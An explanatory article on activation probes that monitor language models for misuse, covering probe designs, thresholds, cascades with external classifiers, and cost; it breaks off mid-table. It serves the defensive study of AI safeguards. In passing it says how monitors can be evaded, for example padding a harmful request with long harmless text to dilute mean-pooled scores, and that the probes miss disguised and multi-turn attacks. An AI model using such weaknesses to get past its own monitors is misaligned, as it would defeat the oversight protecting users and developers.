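# Activation probes that rely on a model's own representations of harm

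## What is an activation probe, and what does it borrow from the model it watches?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes while processing a text. It uses them to predict some property of the text, such as whether a user is asking for help with something harmful. Companies that run large language models have begun to use such probes against misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that its findings informed the probes against cyber-attacks that now run in public versions of Google's Gemini models. A probe needs little extra computation because the model has already done most of it. For the same reason, the probe can detect only information that the model's numbers contain.

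### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model does not work on letters or words directly. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step roughly like this:

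vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + perceptron output

An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the activation after layer 20 is the original token vector plus everything the first twenty layers have added. A prompt of 200 tokens in a model with 32 layers produces 6,400 activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studied four open models whose activations each had between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers.

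Activations are worth reading because attention can mix information from earlier words into later vectors. XSTest, a set of test prompts that pair innocent and dangerous uses of the same alarming words, includes the harmless question "How can I kill a Python process?" By the end of that question, the vectors may combine information about "kill" and "Python", and so differ from the vectors at the end of a question about killing a person. The difference is rarely confined to one of a vector's several thousand numbers. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues explain, and researchers have had more success with directions, which are weighted combinations of many numbers. For monitoring, a feature is a property of the text that one can read from the activations, often along one such direction.

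### The linear probe

The simplest activation probe is a linear probe. It computes

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To compute w·h, we multiply each number in h by the matching weight and add up the results. The sigmoid maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1 without changing the order of any two scores.

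To find w and b, a developer collects examples labeled 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, runs them through the protected model (the one whose use the probe will monitor), and stores the activations from a chosen layer. A standard fitting procedure then adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The protected model does not change. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic fitted their probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which tried to obtain information about building biological weapons. Because each token in a prompt has its own activations, a probe also needs a rule for combining them, such as averaging.

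Alain and Bengio introduced the term "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks to measure how easily the image classes could be separated at that layer. They compared their probes to thermometers taking readings in many places at once, and made sure that the readings never influenced the network.

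A toy case with three numbers per activation shows all the steps. Suppose that fitting has produced w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, and that a prompt gives the activation h = (1.2, 0.4, 0.8). Then

w·h + b = (2 × 1.2) − (1 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.8) − 1 = 1.4

and sigmoid(1.4) is about 0.80. A second prompt, with h = (0.3, 0.9, 0.2), gives 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = −1.2 and a score of about 0.23. If the developer has decided to flag everything above 0.5, the monitor flags the first prompt and lets the second one through.

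If the first activation changes to (2.2, 2.4, 0.8), two of its three numbers are quite different, but the sum is 4.4 − 2.4 + 0.4 − 1, which is 1.4 again. The score stays the same because the change is at right angles to w. A real model's activations have several thousand dimensions, but a linear probe uses only one direction in that space, and as Tsatsos points out, changes at right angles to that direction do not affect its score.

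### Thresholds and error rates

The 0.5 cut-off in the example is a threshold that the developer can change. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor flags at a given threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Suppose four harmful prompts score 0.91, 0.80, 0.62 and 0.35, while five harmless ones score 0.70, 0.40, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 flags three of the four harmful prompts and one of the five harmless ones, so recall is 75% and the false positive rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but lowers recall to 50%.

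AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a monitor's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The nine prompts form 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

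AUROC averages over thresholds that no company would use. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless exchanges a day would raise 10,000 false alarms daily. Cunningham and colleagues therefore judged their probes only on false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, and spaced the rates so that the low end counted as much as the high end. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a great deal was at stake, a wider category than misuse. One design averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on the development data. On separate test data, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%. Some of that gap comes from the change of data, but a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases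 at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

A threshold is also specific to the data used to choose it. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench, because those prompts scored lower overall.

### What an external classifier has and a probe lacks

The main alternative to a probe is an external classifier, a separate model that reads the text of an exchange, such as a second language model instructed to judge whether a request is harmful. This model can use what it learned about poisons or malware in its own training, whether or not the protected model learned the same things. Running it takes extra computation, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate at about 25% when Anthropic's smaller model Claude 3.5 Haiku screens the traffic of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

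A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, has only 4,096 weights and one constant, too few numbers to store a knowledge of toxicology. Training on labelled examples finds the direction in the activations that best separates harmful from harmless, but it cannot add a distinction that the activations lack. If the protected model produced the same activation for a request for a nerve-agent recipe and a question about a pesticide label, no choice of weights and constant could separate them.

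When a probe has several layers of its own, it is harder to separate what the probe has learned from what it takes from the model. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) repeats a common worry that a large enough probe may learn the task itself. A good result would then reflect the probe's training as well as the model's activations.

### Ability, feature and probe weights

Discussions of probes and dangerous knowledge can easily confuse three things. The first is the model's ability to carry out a harmful task, such as writing working instructions for making a toxin. The second is a readable feature, which is a regular difference between the model's activations on requests about toxins and its activations on other requests. The third is the probe's weights, the w and b that a developer has fitted to read that feature.

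A model's activations can show that a text is about a subject even when the model can't answer questions on that subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained language models from scratch on text filtered to remove medical content, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Yet linear probes fitted to the filtered models separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model.

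A readable feature also doesn't have to play any part in what the model does. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature must also have a causal effect on the model's behaviour, and they warn that a successful probe shows only that information is present. A monitor only needs the information to be present, which is possible even in an untrained network. Alain and Bengio put probes on a network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, when its weights were still random, and the probes' error rate fell from 8% to 2% over the random layers. A probe can therefore succeed on a property the model was never taught, because the activations preserve much of the input in a form the probe can easily use.

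A poor probe result is harder to interpret, because the developer may have picked the wrong layer or used too few examples, or the feature may not lie along a straight line. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records that researchers have often taken such a result to mean that the property is absent from the model or unusable. Barez and colleagues say a probe cannot support that conclusion.

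### Filtering the training data

A language model's first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Pretraining filtering removes chosen documents or tokens from that text before training starts, and a model trained on the remaining text is called a filtered model. Unlearning changes a trained model's weights to remove material it has already learned. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place.

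Developers often combine these measures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filtering harmful content from the pretraining data and later safety training as separate parts of the work on one model. Developers also filter out different kinds of content. Beam's filters removed sexual content and personal data, among other things, while O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed text related to biological threats. They suspect that filtering works differently for scientific knowledge than for toxicity, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

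### Carried-over and refitted probes

A developer can put a probe on a filtered model either by reusing the w and b from another model or by fitting new ones on the filtered model's own activations, which gives a refitted probe. In the toy example, suppose a second model contains exactly the same information as the first, but with the first two numbers of every activation swapped. The harmful prompt now gives (0.4, 1.2, 0.8). With the old weights, the sum is 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.4 − 1 = −1.0 and the score is 0.27. The monitor misses the prompt because the old weights point in the wrong direction for the second model. A refitted probe would have w = (−1, 2, 0.5) and score the prompt at 0.80, as before.

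Something like this can happen between real networks, since two separately trained copies of the same design may give their neurons entirely different roles, as Alain and Bengio note. But a probe trained on one model often still works on a close relative. Tsatsos applied probes from four base models to two successors of each, a chat model from the same developer and a reasoning model that the company DeepSeek had made by training the base model further. On XSTest, the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes between two separately trained sizes of the small open model Pythia. These probes worked reasonably well on most datasets but poorly on those about programming code and language. Retraining them on the second model's activations restored the lost performance.

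A filtered model is pretrained from scratch on a different corpus, so there is little reason to expect an old probe's weights to fit it. If they fail, the developer can fit new ones, and according to Tsatsos a few hundred labelled examples are enough. If the refitted probe also fails, despite a sensible choice of layer and enough examples, the filtering may have removed the information it relies on, which is much harder to repair. The central question is therefore whether a model's activations still contain what a newly fitted probe needs to recognise harmful use after developers remove toxic or hazardous text from the pretraining data.

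## How is a probe trained to recognise harmful requests and answers?

Developers fit a new probe to a filtered model by following the same steps as for any other model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published the most detailed accounts of those steps. Anthropic's probes are trained to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google's are trained to detect cyber-attacks.

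### Writing the examples

Anthropic has language models write most of its training examples from a "constitution", a written list of the content an assistant may and may not provide. For the 70,000 prompts on biological weapons, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had Claude 3.5 models write harmful and harmless requests from such a list. They then disguised the requests by translating them, putting them into cipher or wrapping them in jailbreak templates, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

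He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, describe a similar procedure for chemical weapons. A language model split the constitution into single rules and invented experts and amateurs in chemistry. A list of persuasion techniques supplied circumstances such as role-play or an appeal to authority. For each combination of rule, person and circumstance, the model wrote one query that asked for forbidden information and one legitimate question on a related topic. With 50 rules, 20 people and 10 circumstances, this would produce 10,000 pairs. Without such pairs, every harmful example might be about nerve agents and every harmless one about cooking. A direction that tracked chemistry in general would then separate them perfectly, and the probe would flag chemistry students' legitimate questions.

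Kramár and colleagues at Google used a much smaller training set of 3,175 examples. Computer security specialists curated and labelled the short attack prompts. They also collected "hard negatives", harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how hackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach.

A probe's training labels can be scores between 0 and 1. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a large fine-tuned classifier score each exchange, then trained the probe to match those scores. Labels of exactly 0 or 1 worked about as well. The researchers used only a quarter of their examples because adding more did not improve the probe.

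### Recording activations and choosing layers

The amount of activation data depends mostly on how many layers the probe reads. An exchange of 3,000 tokens, about the average length in the weapons datasets of He and colleagues, produces roughly 25 megabytes of activations at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, if each number takes two bytes. All 32 layers produce almost 800 megabytes. Kramár and colleagues read a single layer halfway through the model and stored its activations on disk, which let them test new probe designs quickly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues read every layer and found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to store and reload them.

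To read several layers at once, a developer joins their activations end to end into one long vector and fits one weight for each number. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares probes that read different numbers of layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe that read every layer had the lowest attack success rate, about 1.4%. The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which hired attackers had tried to obtain information about weapons. An attack succeeded if the model's answer was harmful and the probe never flagged it. The attackers had been working against other systems, so the 1.4% does not show how well the probe would work against people trying to evade it. Kramár and colleagues did not test probes that read every layer, which they list as a limitation of their work.

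A developer can also choose which part of a layer the probe reads. Most probes read the residual stream. A study by He and colleagues also tried the separate outputs of each layer's attention part and perceptron, scoring the probes with a version of AUROC that weights low false positive rates more heavily. On chemical weapons, probes on the perceptron outputs beat probes on the residual stream by between 6.6 and 12 percentage points in three open models. On biological weapons, the best alternative to the residual stream led by only 1.5 to 3.6 points, and which part worked best varied between models.

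### Fitting the weights

Fitting usually means minimising the cross-entropy loss. For an example to which the probe assigns the score p, the loss is

−log(p) if the label is 1, and −log(1 − p) if the label is 0

A harmful prompt has a loss of about 0.11 if its score is 0.9 and about 2.3 if its score is 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues first rescaled the activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They also added a penalty on large weights, which helps keep a probe with thousands of weights from fitting chance patterns in the training data.

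Some probes need no fitting. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes one that averages the activations of the harmful examples and, separately, those of the harmless ones. It scores a new prompt by taking the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and the harmful average, then subtracting their cosine similarity to the harmless average. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

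### Why averaging hides a short harmful passage

The simplest rule for combining tokens is mean pooling. Write z_t = w·h_t + b for the raw score of token t before the sigmoid, also called its logit. Mean pooling averages these raw scores over all T tokens:

score = sigmoid((z_1 + z_2 + … + z_T) / T)

This uses some evidence from every token, and for training the developer needs to keep only one averaged vector per prompt. But suppose that harmless tokens have a raw score of −2 and harmful ones a raw score of 4. In a prompt of 40 tokens, half of them harmful, the average is 1 and the final score is 0.73. If the same 20 harmful tokens sit in a prompt of 2,000, the average is

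(20 × 4 − 1,980 × 2) / 2,000 = −1.94

and the final score is 0.126. A prompt with no harmful tokens at all would score 0.119. An attacker could therefore hide a request from this probe by pasting a long harmless document around it.

The exponential moving average (EMA) probe uses the same trained weights but keeps a running score that favours recent tokens. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues computed

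EMA_t = 0.5 × sigmoid(z_t) + 0.5 × EMA_(t−1)

starting from 0, and took the highest value reached anywhere in the prompt. In the example, the running score stays near 0.12 through the harmless text, rises above 0.95 within five harmful tokens and peaks at about 0.98, however long the rest of the prompt is. The design is also easy to set off by accident. One stray token with a raw score of 4 lifts the running score to 0.55, and a longer prompt contains more chances for a stray token.

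A suffix probe leaves the gathering of evidence to the protected model. The developer appends a fixed question after the prompt, asking whether the dialogue contains harmful biological information, and reads only the activation of the last token:

score = sigmoid(w·h_T + b)

By the time the model reaches that token, its attention can have combined the parts of the prompt that bear on the question. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that suffix and EMA probes performed about equally well, and that both beat mean pooling. The suffix takes more computation because the protected model has to process the extra text. They put this at about 3% of the model's own computation, compared with 0.1% for the EMA probe, though the second figure is only illustrative. A suffix probe probably also depends more than the other designs on whether the model can answer the question, which matters if the model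 has never read about the subject.

### Learned weights, maxima and rolling windows

An attention probe learns which tokens to count. In Google's version a small perceptron first converts each activation h_j into a shorter vector y_j. The probe has two further learned vectors, q and v, and computes

weight of token j = exp(q·y_j) / (exp(q·y_1) + … + exp(q·y_T))

raw score = sum over all tokens of (weight of token j) × (v·y_j)

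The vector q determines how much a token counts, and v determines whether it counts as evidence of harm. A probe can have several such pairs, called heads, and add up their results. If q·y is 5 for the harmful tokens in the example and 0 for the rest, each harmful token counts as much as about 148 harmless ones. The 20 harmful tokens receive 60% of the total weight in the prompt of 2,000 tokens, and the raw score is 1.6, enough for a final score of 0.83. But every harmless token still gets a little weight, so in a prompt of a million tokens, which Gemini models accept, the harmful passage has only 0.3% of the weight and the raw score falls back to −1.98.

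Kramár and colleagues designed the MultiMax probe to prevent this dilution. It replaces the weighted average with the highest value that any token reaches, and adds up the results over the heads:

raw score = sum over heads of max_j (v_head·y_j)

Taking the maximum score prevents harmless text from diluting a high score, but harmless text can still contain a token that happens to score high, as with the EMA probe. McKenzie and colleagues averaged the scores within a short window, moved the window along the text and kept the highest average. The Gemini version, a compromise that builds on this method, takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then the maximum over all windows. A single odd token then has to outweigh its neighbours, and text outside a window doesn't affect that window's average.

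The probe designs were trained only on short examples, then tested on long prompts that placed a harmful request before, after or among whole codebases.

| Design | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
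| Attention in rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The designs differ by less than 7 percentage points on short attacks, but mean pooling misses nearly all long ones. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to linear probes. On a set of public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression in earlier work. They attribute the lower score to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. Better settings might narrow the gap between designs on short prompts, but averaging over a long document would still dilute the signal from harmful text.

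Training on long prompts also solves the problem. An attention probe trained on long examples missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but training it took 22 times the computing resources because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. An automated search reached a solution closer to MultiMax. The search used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The two designs that Kramár and colleagues examined closely both took maxima over tokens.

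### Setting the threshold

At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary users' chats with a chatbot. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues weighted each kind of error and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average error on validation data, which they had kept out of training. They gave missed attacks a weight of 5, false alarms on hard negatives 2 and false alarms on ordinary traffic 50. Under this rule, lowering the threshold to catch another 10% of the attacks in one dataset is worthwhile only if it flags less than another 1% of the ordinary traffic. They had first given missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it because the resulting probes missed far too many.

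They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run with the lowest validation error, using the same weighted error. Choosing the run this way typically lowered the error on the test data by 0.003, while moving from mean pooling to the best design lowered it by 0.039.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

The Gemini experiments covered only user inputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a probe that also reads the model's answer and can stop the answer partway. Such a streaming probe must produce a score after every token, based only on the text so far. But the training labels apply to whole exchanges and don't mark the token at which an exchange becomes harmful.

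The probe starts from the raw score z_t of each token and averages it with those of the 15 tokens before it:

average at token t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

If one token in a window of 16 scores 4 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.6, so a high average requires several suspicious tokens close together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used this sliding window only in training. The deployed probe uses an exponential moving average instead, which requires storing one number between tokens rather than the last 16 scores.

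Each label applies to a whole exchange, including any harmless text before the harmful part. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless explanation of a chemical reaction. The first then turns to making a nerve agent and is labelled 1, while the second stays harmless and is labelled 0. A language model computes each activation from the text up to that point, so the activations are identical throughout the shared opening. If the training loss counted every token equally, each token of the opening would contribute −log(p) from the first exchange and −log(1 − p) from the second, where p is the probability of harm that the probe assigns. The sum of these terms is lowest at p = 0.5, so training would push the probe to assign the harmless explanation a 50% probability of being harmful.

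The softmax-weighted loss avoids this by giving each position a weight that depends on the probe's own score there:

weight at t = exp(average at t) / (sum of exp(average) over all positions)

loss = sum over t of (weight at t) × (cross-entropy loss at t)

Suppose the harmful exchange has 100 opening positions with an average score of −4 and 20 later positions with an average score of 3. The opening makes up five sixths of the exchange but receives less than 0.5% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no increase in its loss, provided that it scores the later part high.

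The same rule heavily penalises false alarms in a harmless exchange. If 119 positions have an average of −4 and one has an average of 3, that one position receives 90% of the weight and accounts for nearly all of the loss. This suits streaming, where a single flag blocks the rest of an answer. Weighting positions by confidence in either direction would not work, because in a harmful exchange it would penalise the probe for being sure that the opening was harmless.

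In ablation tests, which remove one component at a time, a probe with neither the window nor the weighted loss let through the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. A window of about 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also tried a loss based on the highest score reached so far, but it did worse, possibly because the probe then learns from only one position in the text at each training step.

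He and colleagues argue that the softmax weighting still relies too much on a few high-scoring tokens, which causes false alarms on harmless text full of technical terms. Their version averages the eight highest-scoring windows and adds a penalty when the scores within a harmless exchange vary widely. With Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the windows raised the low-false-positive AUROC on chemical weapons from 78.9% to 81.0%, and adding the penalty raised it to 81.7%. Repeated runs of the new method varied by almost 3 points, so the Llama result alone is weak evidence, but Qwen3 and Gemma 2 also showed gains of 1 to 3 points.

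Attention probes can also run on a stream, without a new calculation over the whole text at every token. Kramár and colleagues show that the probe only needs to store two numbers per head, the current weighted average and the logarithm of the total weight so far, and update both with each new token.

### What a probe adds to the cost of each token

A linear probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. With L layers of d numbers each, that makes 2Ld operations per token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues work this out for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, to which they attribute 46 layers and a width of 4,096:

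2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832

They compare this with a separate classifier built on Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so the classifier needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many as the probe.

The dimensions are wrong, however. The configuration of Gemma 3 27B quoted on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, has 62 layers and a width of 5,376. The figure of 46 layers fits the previous generation, according to the model list in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), but a configuration file for that model on Hugging Face has a width of 4,608, so 4,096 fits neither. With the published dimensions, the probe needs

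2 × 62 × 5,376 = 666,624

operations per token. The estimate for the classifier is a little high as well. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 3.2 billion parameters for the 4B model outside the table that converts tokens into vectors, which implies about 6.4 billion operations. After both corrections the classifier is still roughly 9,600 times as expensive as the probe. The protected model itself, with 25.6 billion such parameters, performs about 51 billion operations per token, and a probe on all of its layers adds about a thousandth of one percent to that.

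## How well do probes work as the first filter in a deployed system?

A probe uses little enough computation to run on every exchange, but it is usually not accurate enough to block users by itself, because it can miss many harmful exchanges when its threshold is set to keep false alarms tolerable. Companies therefore use probes as the first stage of a cascade, in which the probe scores every exchange and sends those above a threshold to a slower, more accurate classifier. A false alarm from the probe then uses some extra computation but does not block a legitimate user, so the developer can set a much lower threshold.

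### What a cascade costs

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write the average cost of checking an exchange as

cost = C1 + f·C2

C1 is the cost of the first stage, C2 is the cost of the second, and f is the share of harmless exchanges that the first stage escalates. The formula leaves out harmful exchanges because they are a negligible share of real traffic.

If the second stage is a classifier as large as the protected model, it uses about 100% of that model's computation for each input it checks (C2 = 100). With a probe that uses an illustrative 0.1% and escalates 5% of traffic, the average total is 0.1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.1%. A small language model that uses 2% would bring the total to 7% at the same escalation rate. If the first stage escalates only 1% of traffic, the totals are 1.1% and 3%, so using a probe saves proportionally more computation when less traffic is escalated.

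With a probe in front, C1 almost disappears and the cost depends on f. The figures in *Constitutional Classifiers++* fit this well. Before adding probes, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested a cascade of two language models. The first cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, which gives

C2/3 + 0.1·C2 = 0.433·C2

This cascade cost 27.8 on a scale where Anthropic's previous system costs 100, so C2 must be about 64. The later production system also uses Claude Haiku 4.5 for its second stage, but its first stage is a probe that escalates 5.5% of traffic. The formula predicts a cost of 0.055 × 64 = 3.5, which matches the published figure. Most of the saving comes from dropping the small language model, which accounted for 77% of the earlier cascade's cost.

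By the same arithmetic, if a probe on a filtered model were weaker and had to escalate 20% of traffic to catch as many attacks, the cost would rise from 3.5 to 12.8, still less than half the cost of the cascade without a probe.

### Why the first stage limits recall

In the simplest cascade, an exchange that the first stage doesn't escalate passes with no further check. The system stops a harmful exchange only if both stages flag it, so

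system recall = first-stage recall × share of escalated harmful exchanges that the second stage flags

The last factor is at most 1, so the system's recall cannot exceed the first stage's. Suppose the probe escalates 90 of 100 harmful exchanges. A second stage that catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives will stop about 86. Even a perfect second stage would stop only 90, because it never receives the other ten. If filtering the training data weakened the probe so that it escalated only 60, the system could stop at most 60, however well the second classifier detected weapons content.

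The cascade also raises a false alarm only when both stages flag a harmless exchange, so its false positive rate can't exceed that of either stage. How much lower it is depends on how often the stages make the same mistakes. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second flags 0.1%, the combined rate is 0.005% if their errors are independent, but 0.1% if the first stage also flags every harmless exchange that the second flags.

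However, independent errors increase the number of missed attacks. Two stages that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 10% if they miss the same ones, but 19% if their misses are independent. A developer can limit this loss by setting the first threshold low enough that the probe misses very few attacks. At such thresholds, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that the cascade sometimes slightly outperformed its strong second stage alone. They think the probe removed many more of the second stage's false positives than of its correct detections. At high thresholds, their cascade could do worse than the probe alone, because it treated all unescalated prompts as equally harmless and so discarded the probe's ranking of them.

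Kramár and colleagues give the probe two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, prompts that score above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model decides the rest. This saves computation on obvious attacks as well as obviously harmless prompts. However, the language model only receives prompts between the thresholds, so it cannot catch attacks that score below the lower one, which limits recall, or correct false alarms on harmless prompts that score above the upper one.

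### How accurate is a probe beside a separate classifier?

The 2025 Anthropic study compared probes with classifiers fine-tuned from models of several sizes. All were trained on the same set of roughly 70,000 synthetic prompts. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 generated ones, some disguised in ways absent from the training data, and 2,500 that people had written while attacking other Anthropic systems.

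The best probes performed better than a classifier that used 2% as much compute as the protected model, but worse than one that used 9%. The mean-pooling probe performed worse than even the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also built a classifier by retraining only the protected model's last layer. It performed nearly as well as a classifier that used 25%, at an illustrative 4.25%. As the first stage of a cascade, either this classifier or the moving-average probe cut the compute needed to check prompts more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The probe was the better choice when the total compute budget was below 5% of the protected model's.

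The probes that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* compare better, perhaps because they read every layer and had an improved training loss. On the 7,000 exchanges from hired attackers, the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let through fewer attacks than a classifier a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, and almost matched one built on Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, although all of them flagged 0.1% of ordinary WildChat conversations. Classifiers with equal false positive rates on everyday chat can therefore differ in how often they wrongly flag biologists and chemists.

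Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied only inputs related to cyber-attacks. They compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini models prompted to judge the same inputs. The probe they selected for further work, which uses attention in rolling windows, had a weighted test error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. Kramár and colleagues write that a close variant of the probe outperformed all the language models, but their results table gives that variant an error of 2.50%, worse than Flash and Pro. The uncertainty ranges are wide, so it is fairer to call the probes and the language models comparable than to call either better.

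The overall averages conceal large differences between kinds of input.

| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automatically disguised attacks missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
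| Long harmless coding prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The probe flagged about half as many legitimate security questions as Flash did, but missed twice as many attacks that developed over several turns. Many of the probes trained only on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Long prompts can also be hard for a small language model, and Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks.

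### Probes and classifiers make different mistakes

A probe and a language model make different errors, so combining them can work better than using either alone. Kramár and colleagues' two-threshold cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, while sending about 8% of cases to Flash. Sending more cases eventually made the results worse, because Flash's wrong answers replaced correct ones from the probe. They also report a cascade that beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The size of the improvement is doubtful, because the best settings came from a sweep of thresholds plotted on the test data and many of the uncertainty ranges overlap. The 8% figure also comes from a collection of test sets, and the rate could be different on live traffic.

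Cunningham, Wei and colleagues combined classifiers by averaging their raw scores:

combined score = α × (score of classifier 1) + (1 − α) × (score of classifier 2)

The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either one alone. Combining two external classifiers helped only modestly, even though it cost more to run. To find out why, the researchers compared how each pair ranked the attack attempts. The probe's and the Haiku classifier's rankings were less similar than those of the two external classifiers, although all three had trained on the same distribution. This is likely because an external classifier interprets the text from scratch, while the probe uses what the protected model has computed about it.

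The researchers chose the weight α on the test data, which tends to make results look better than they are, but a plain average did nearly as well. When they sent only the exchanges with high probe scores to the Haiku classifier, the combination still stopped more attacks than the classifier alone, using about a hundredth of the compute.

Anthropic's production system uses the same idea. For an escalated exchange, it computes

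final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system refuses anything with a final score above 0, and the external classifier gives two exchanges a score of −1, leaning towards harmless. If the probe's score is 3, the final score is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2 and the system refuses. If the probe's score is 0.5, the final score is about −0.18 and the exchange passes. The probe determines which exchanges go to the external classifier, and its score then has more than half of the weight in the final score. If pretraining filtering made the probe worse, both steps would get worse unless the developer changed the weights.

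### A month of traffic at Anthropic

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It was a shadow deployment, so the system recorded its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%.

In a million exchanges, the probe would pass 945,000 and escalate 55,000. The system would refuse 500 of those escalated and allow the other 54,500 after a second check. If the probe blocked everything it flagged at that threshold, it would refuse 110 times as many exchanges. Some of the 500 may be real attempts to obtain weapons information, so the refusal rate isn't quite a false positive rate. But if harmful requests are as rare as Anthropic's researchers assume, most of the 500 are probably harmless.

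The paper compares this system with three others. The first is the previous generation, which used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. The second is the exchange classifier, a single language model that reads the prompt and answer together. The third is the cascade of two language models.

| System | Relative compute | Refusals per million | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts |
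|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 730 | 13 | 695,000 |
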